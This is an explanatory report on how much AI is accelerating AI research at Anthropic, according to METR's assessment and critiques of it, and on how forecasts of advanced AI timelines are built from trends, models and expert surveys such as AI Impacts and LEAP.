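Developers now use their own AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a better model could help them build the next one sooner, and that one could help even more. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without people, recursive self-improvement. Forecasters who extend a past doubling time into the future may be too cautious, because they assume that researchers will keep improving AI only about as effectively as they have so far.

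People often confuse AI research acceleration with labour uplift. AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help in the research. Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it, and is usually larger. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to program an experiment from a day to an hour. That is a large gain for the programmer, but if the experiment then runs for a week on a thousand chips, the result arrives less than a day sooner.

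### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

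METR examined the question inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal forecasts. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

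The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 across METR's alternative choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change.

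METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This overall judgement allows for more uncertainty than the confidence interval does. It covers only well-specified tasks, where a model has a clear goal and a tester can check the result. METR's staff disagreed, although most of those on the project came to hold this view.

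### Did the trend really change?

Three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, strongly influence the result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes data from the new models. People outside Anthropic can't yet test these models.

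The same scores also fit a one-time jump followed by an acceleration smaller than a doubling. Claude Mythos is a larger model than Claude Opus, and a larger model can raise the best score in one jump without any change in the speed of research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Mythos arrived. The scores then fit well with growth afterwards at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or 1.69 times if the change in slope comes ten weeks later. dprkay thinks METR is right about the present pace, but that the figure for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5.

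Public models give weaker support for a doubling in the pace of progress. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's score has recently risen by about 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. Epoch AI's public index, which covers all developers, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, with no comparable change in 2026. The two indices may use slightly different scales, and the public one omits Anthropic's unreleased models. But developers usually release their models, or successors to them, eventually. If Anthropic's best public scores keep rising at 15 points a year through 2027, the case for a doubling will look much weaker.

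Even an accurate index could misstate how quickly AI is becoming useful. METR says its estimate may be too high, partly because the index focuses on checkable tasks and partly because Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam's estimates from real use make the focus on checkable tasks a more serious concern, because they show a widening gap between benchmark performance and ordinary work. METR also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

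### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, meaning computing power, was not the cause. Anthropic's computing power did grow, but it had been growing before October 2025 too, so it can't explain why progress sped up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

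The people METR interviewed did not all agree about the causes. dprkay counts 11 researchers quoted in the report, two of whom mentioned hiring. One of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it could soon. The assessment therefore supports the claim that people improve models faster when they use AI, but not the stronger claim that AI is improving itself.

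The public can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, according to the newsletter thezvi. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

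Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that describing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with less evidence for the claim that matters most to forecasts.

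There are some reasons to trust METR here. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. It also criticised the redactions, even though it could lose future access by doing so. But Anthropic withheld a few pieces of data it considered too sensitive and dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Readers can reasonably be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but noticeably less confident that AI caused most of the speedup.

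Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. In September, it reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, but did not claim a doubling, as thezvi notes. According to Brinsa, the private version of its August report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold in July. These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent because they all rely on Anthropic's records.

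On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. For the same reason, the filing is weaker evidence of a completed doubling than a headline about it would suggest. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of the pace.

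### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Her argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

She begins by treating a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Growth rates of things that are multiplied together add up:

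growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose capability used to grow by three units a year, one from compute and two from algorithms. For growth to double to six units a year while compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply five, which is 2.5 times as many as before. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally, algorithmic progress would have to triple. Cotra arrives at the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

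Next she asks how much more labour this takes. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining inputs, and assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than it would have anyway, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

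The final step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Because hiring grows at roughly its old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at this pace, the uplift from AI would need to be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams have to coordinate and can't make one long chain of thought go ten times faster.

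The conclusion depends heavily on the overall speed-up she starts from. The table repeats her first two steps with other values. The lower figure in each range applies if compute previously contributed half as much as algorithms, and the higher figure applies if they contributed equally.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Required speed-up in algorithmic progress | Required labour uplift before diminishing returns |
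|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 thus allows anything from a doubling of labour to a 25-fold increase. The estimate also depends on giving labour and chips equal weight, which means that tripling algorithmic progress takes 9 times the labour. It would take about 5 times the labour if labour counted for two thirds, and 27 times if it counted for one third. If experiments were a hard limit, so that no amount of extra thinking could make up for a shortage of chips, extra labour could not produce a speed-up this large, and another explanation would be more likely.

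Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Infobae reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because individual productivity is different from the speed of a whole company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) also objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Someone who finishes her code in a twelfth of the time may forget to count meetings, waiting and code that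 nobody needed. The agreement between the figures of 10 and 12 therefore adds little evidence. Anyone who started from METR's lower figure of 1.3 would conclude that the staff were exaggerating several times over.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a more objective number, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, provided that a line of code is as useful and concise as it used to be. That is a big assumption, because AI models can produce a lot of code that people would have left out, and colleagues at METR disagree with him. His estimate supports a substantial uplift but not a tenfold one, since even if research consisted entirely of coding, eight times the code would mean at most eight times the output.

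### Would the gains compound?

A doubled pace would make many plans out of date, but the effect would be far greater if the pace kept increasing. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at practically everything) within a year. Whether that happens depends on how strong the feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that METR published in July, discusses a model of when feedback becomes strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

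As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubles the work that researchers get done with AI, while experiment compute stays fixed. On Cotra's formula, each doubling then makes research go √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. The next doubling arrives sooner only if it takes less than 1.41 times as much research as the last one. If one doubling took six months and each later one needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, the next three would take about 5.1, 4.3 and 3.7 months. If each needs 1.6 times as much, they would take about 6.8, 7.7 and 8.7 months. AI keeps making researchers more productive in both cases, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first.

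One year of faster progress at one company could be the start of a compounding process or a one-off gain from learning to use coding agents, and it is weak evidence for either. METR looked for obstacles and found no evidence of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

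Cost could limit how much AI speeds up its own development. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's published figures that a researcher there at the 90th percentile of usage was using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, three more doublings would bring it to $6,000 per researcher per day. Cheaper models would help, but spending can't keep doubling every few weeks for long. Reinforcement learning may also take up too much of the training budget already for its share to double again.

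### How forecasters turn the speed-up into dates

Before this evidence existed, forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The two organisations asked them how likely it was that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. Effective compute combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so a new model that doubles both has four times as much.

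The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups were asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that level. They disagreed far more about the consequences, such as disasters on the scale of Covid-19 or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold acceleration. The survey had 18 participants, chosen for convenience, so these numbers are a rough indication of opinion at the time.

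METR's finding of a doubling over one year doesn't settle the survey's question, but a "yes" is closer than "threefold" suggests because the survey's baseline ended in 2024, before progress sped up. Epoch AI's index rose by about eight points a year before April 2024. Three times that rate is about 24 points a year, and dprkay estimates Anthropic's recent pace at 29. If index points correspond roughly to growth in effective compute and Anthropic keeps up this pace for two years, the answer could be yes.

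The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had built a much more detailed model and was still surprised by the acceleration. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates imply AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months ahead of the scenario. A simple version of the calculation attributes 80% of the extra growth to AI, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a less than 4% chance of acceleration that large by November. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

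Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They first extended several recent trends, then used their full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
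| Exponential trend in staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The automation levels come from an index Anthropic published in September 2026. According to the index, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would get through their work only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any tenfold uplift would therefore have to come from AI assistance with the remaining work.

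The forecast depends as much on the shape of the curve as on the data. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. The remaining tasks may be the hardest, in which case neither curve would predict the last few per cent well.

The full model simulates how AI capability and AI research affect each other. Many of its settings are uncertain, so Lifland and colleagues ran it many times with different values, producing one possible history per run. They kept only the histories in which AI-driven acceleration reaches 1.7 in November 2026. In those, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later because the remaining histories grew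 more slowly.

Filtering is a sensible way to update a model, but it treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. A forecaster who gave 4% to acceleration of 1.7 or more should not jump to 100% after reading METR's report. If such a report is ten times as likely when the acceleration is real as when it isn't, her probability should rise to about 29%, and if it is fifty times as likely, to about 68%. Her final forecast should combine the filtered histories with those in which acceleration is smaller. It should also allow for the model being wrong, since a model that gave under 4% to what apparently happened may be missing something important.

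The median filtered history also assumes that AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's by September 2026, which outsiders can partly check. That level of taste is hard to reconcile with the tests in which METR's staff found none of the models' proposed evaluations useful and in which agents abandoned promising ideas after poor experiments. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at this, but the public evidence suggests that February 2027 is too early. The simple extrapolations agree more closely with one another, but several use the same Anthropic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

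The group's forecasters all think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published within a week of METR's report and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think any errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

The 2027 forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models, as KSL reported. If a reader accepts a 50% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 without a slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date, her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Lifland and colleagues argue for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If automation has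 not arrived by 2028, a slowdown could be the reason, so the missed date alone would not show that their forecast was poor.

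## How are forecasts obtained from experts, and how does the method change the answer?

Most published dates for advanced AI come from asking people. These dates are usually later than the 2027 dates that the AI Futures Project gets from its trends and model, and they vary widely. In one survey, AI researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the surveyors asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098.

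Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. The organisers decide whom to ask, how to word the questions, whether the experts see each other's answers and how to combine the results. Any of these choices can shift the forecast by years, and some by decades.

### The main procedures

In a one-off survey, an organiser sends many people the same questions and combines their answers. This avoids relying on only the most prominent experts, because people who never give interviews count as much as those who do. But respondents usually answer quickly, can't learn from each other and get no feedback on their accuracy.

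Experts can learn from each other in a meeting, but junior members may defer to senior ones, and few people like to retract a view in public. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid these problems. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasoning, the experts revise their forecasts, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much.

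Suppose five experts date a milestone to 2032, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2090. The expert who said 2090 had assumed a chip shortage, but learns from another expert's comments that it has ended and moves to 2055. The expert who said 2060 moves to 2045 because he dislikes being far from the median. Both changes make the group look more united, but only the first reflects new information, so the reasons experts give for revising are better evidence than the narrower range.

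Unlike the previous two procedures, a forecasting tournament rewards accuracy. It sets many questions that resolve within months or a few years and ranks participants with a rule such as the Brier score. Superforecasters earned their name in such tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, so anyone who relies on them for AGI dates assumes that their skill carries over to technology in the 2040s.

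A prediction market uses money as the incentive. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If it costs 45 cents and a trader thinks the event is 60% likely, she expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the probability is below 45% sell, which pushes the price down. Observers read the resulting price as a probability. Confident traders bet more, so their opinions affect the price more, without an organiser having to choose the experts.

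That reading works badly for distant events. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in 20 years is worth 46 cents to her today, so she shouldn't pay more than that even for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar then. A price of 30 cents could then mean a probability of about 66%. Some markets pay interest to reduce the problem, but no market can pay out usefully on a catastrophe that destroys it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s. Language models did most of the work on this review for RAND, and researchers directed them and checked and revised the text.

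Structured disagreement is based on the view that knowing why opposed camps disagree may be more useful than averaging their forecasts. The organiser brings the camps together and looks for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Suppose two people both give a 30% chance of a disaster if AI can run a company unaided by 2030, and 2% if it can't. One thinks AI has a 60% chance of getting there, and the other thinks 5%. Their overall probabilities of a disaster are 18.8% and 3.4%, but they will agree once they find out whether AI can do it. If they agreed about the capability and disagreed about the danger, finding out would not resolve their disagreement. The disagreement about disasters in the 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute was of this second kind.

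### Cooke's classical model

All these procedures leave open how much weight each expert should get. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed deciding this by testing the experts. In his "classical model", the analyst mixes the questions of interest with "seed questions", whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

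These three values create four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 seed questions about one true answer should fall below her low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Cooke measures how far her actual counts are from this pattern with

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a band and p is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. Higher is better here, unlike the calibration error in the Brier score.

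An expert can be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also gives her an information score, which is higher the narrower her ranges are compared with a broad reference range. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The table shows three invented experts, with a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
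|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Ben | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.17 | 20% |
| Carl | 5, 5, 4, 6 | 0.00001 | 2.4 | 0.00003 | 0 |

Carl's ranges are the narrowest, which makes him sound the most knowledgeable, but they missed 11 of the 20 true answers, when he had claimed they would miss only about two. Ben's ranges missed six. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl's forecasts imply probabilities of 30%, 60% and 95% that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. Weighting them equally gives 62%. Cooke's weights give 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60%, or 36%.

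Calibration dominates the result because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ by much less. This guards sensibly against confident experts, but it makes the choice of seed questions very important. For AI, an analyst could use next year's benchmark scores or company revenues as seeds. These would identify experts who understand the present trend, but those experts might not be the ones who understand the obstacles that appear in 2040. The seeds would also be related, so an expert's single mistake about the overall pace of progress could look like 20 separate failures.

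### The AI Impacts survey

The longest-running survey of AI researchers uses a new sample for each round. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

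The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year when each milestone reaches a 50% probability. The dates for the first three rounds come from a post on the forum LessWrong, *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. Those for the last round come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round.

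| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio reports that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. The biggest revision came between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts widened its invitations from two venues to six in 2023, so some of the change could in principle come from asking different people.

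A 10% response rate could bias the results, because respondents and non-respondents may hold different views. If half of respondents expected HLMI by 2042 but 30% of non-respondents did, the share among everyone invited would be 32%. In *FAQ*, Grace defends the method, mostly using data from 2023, when 15% responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI gave a median 5% risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

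That is good evidence that the high estimates of risk did not come from worried people answering more often. It is weaker evidence that the forecast dates are free of response bias. Grace reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI earlier and were only 84% as likely as average to respond, so correcting for their lower response rate would bring the date forward.

Thin coverage of the leading AI companies probably works in the same direction. Those companies publish less and less at the venues that supplied the addresses, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. Company leaders have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes in a summary of another survey. Company researchers see unreleased models, so their views are valuable, but they also benefit if investors and customers believe that their products will soon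 do almost any task. Including more of them would make the sample better informed, but its forecasts might not be better calibrated.

The survey answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. In that time, METR's estimate of the leading 50% time horizon rose from under an hour to more than 16 hours. The 2042 forecast is therefore an old measure of AI researchers' views. Every revision since 2016 has moved the date earlier, so a new survey would more likely produce an earlier date than a later one.

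### How wording moves the date

The 56-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to defend as a considered opinion. Grace originally meant "task" to be very general, so that an occupation counts as one complicated task. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI, the milestone for tasks, cannot come first. Yet respondents put it first by decades in all four surveys. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions were framed may contribute.

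One plausible explanation is that the two words bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests something short and technical, like writing a program or translating a page, which AI already does well. "Occupation" suggests surgeons, teachers and priests, along with the clients, laws and physical work their jobs involve. If this is right, the researchers don't have a settled view of the date, so neither number is their "real" one.

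The form of the question also affects forecasts, even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts gives a random half of its respondents a probability and asks for a year, and gives the other half a year and asks for a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that in the 2023 survey, the median respondent asked for a year expected HLMI to have a 50% chance within 20 years, or by about 2043. Among those asked for a probability, the median was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only for a period of 40 years, or by about 2063.

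The published date of 2047 for HLMI combines answers to both forms of the question but leaves out those about occupations. Adamczewski thinks reporters have mentioned this date far more often than the later figure for occupations. He combines the two milestones and takes medians, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes the 50% date 26 years later using the same survey answers. He is only moderately confident that combining the milestones is an improvement, and some readers will reasonably prefer to keep them separate because their definitions differ. His advice to report at least two points on the distribution is harder to dispute. In the peer-reviewed paper on the same survey, Korzekwa and his co-authors report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 as well as 50% by 2047. A government that heard only the second figure might prepare very differently.

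### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A panel that surveys the same people repeatedly can show whether they have changed their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute asks a sample of the public the same questions.

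In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, about nine months apart, on a ten-point scale of technological importance where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so a change in who answered can't explain these rises. The averages hide larger individual changes in both directions, as 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

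The same survey, from April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is demanding because a system that falls short in even one of these occupations does not qualify.

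The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, a condition headlines tend to omit. An expert who gave the median answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Her overall chance would be 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate for the panel as a whole, because different people can give the median answer to each question.

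The definition explains much of the gap with forecasts of 2027. A company could have an excellent automated AI researcher while AI was still worse than good professionals in law or management. LEAP's experts also expected a narrower skill much sooner. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

LEAP settles the AGI question by asking its own panelists, so it doesn't need an official judge. The drawback is that respondents have to predict what other people will say, which can confuse readers. For its first report, the institute gave respondents three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say that the world most resembled each. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated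 that description.

The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the chance that most of them will choose it. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that progress is so fast that 95% of panelists choose "rapid", and a 90% chance that only 15% do. She expects a share of 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%, but sees only a 10% chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Another post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argues that three scenarios were too few. Respondents who expected progress slower than the slow scenario could not record that view, so even the corrected figure depends on which scenarios the survey offered.

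### Economists, AI specialists and growth

Economic forecasts can separate how capable AI will become from how those capabilities will change the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking for forecasts both with and without an assumption about how fast AI improves. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

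The median respondent in every group expected substantial AI progress by 2030 but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%. Typical official and private forecasts cited in the paper's abstract are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The groups thus expected AI to raise growth somewhat, but to nowhere near the explosive rates that some AI developers describe.

Economists changed their forecasts for 2050 more when the researchers asked them to assume extremely rapid progress by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a blog post quoting a summary of the paper, gives these forecasts as annual growth of 3.5%, a labour force participation rate of 55% (about 10 million fewer jobs) and the richest tenth holding 80% of wealth. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes an economy about a fifth larger after 20 years.

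Karger and colleagues then calculated that different views about AI's capabilities, measured as the variation between scenarios, accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts. Nearly all the rest came from different views about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

Two economists can agree on the chance of rapid AI progress and still forecast different economic growth. Suppose both put that chance at 20% and expect 2% growth without rapid progress. If AI does advance rapidly, one expects 3% growth and the other expects 8%. Their overall forecasts are then 2.2% and 3.2%. To resolve the disagreement, they need evidence about how quickly firms reorganise, which jobs remain hard to automate, and whether shortages of energy or materials hold back production, rather than more benchmark results.

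This finding means that polling AI specialists is of limited use for forecasting jobs and growth. They may well know more than economists about the next model, but differing views on AI progress account for only a small part of the disagreement. The paper's respondents could still all overestimate or all underestimate the pace of AI, and a measure of disagreement would not reveal the shared error.

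### Combining the answers

Organisers usually reduce the forecasts they collect to one number. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, so a few extreme answers barely affect it. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the mean probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. Both are correct summaries, so a writer can accurately report either the more or the less alarming figure.

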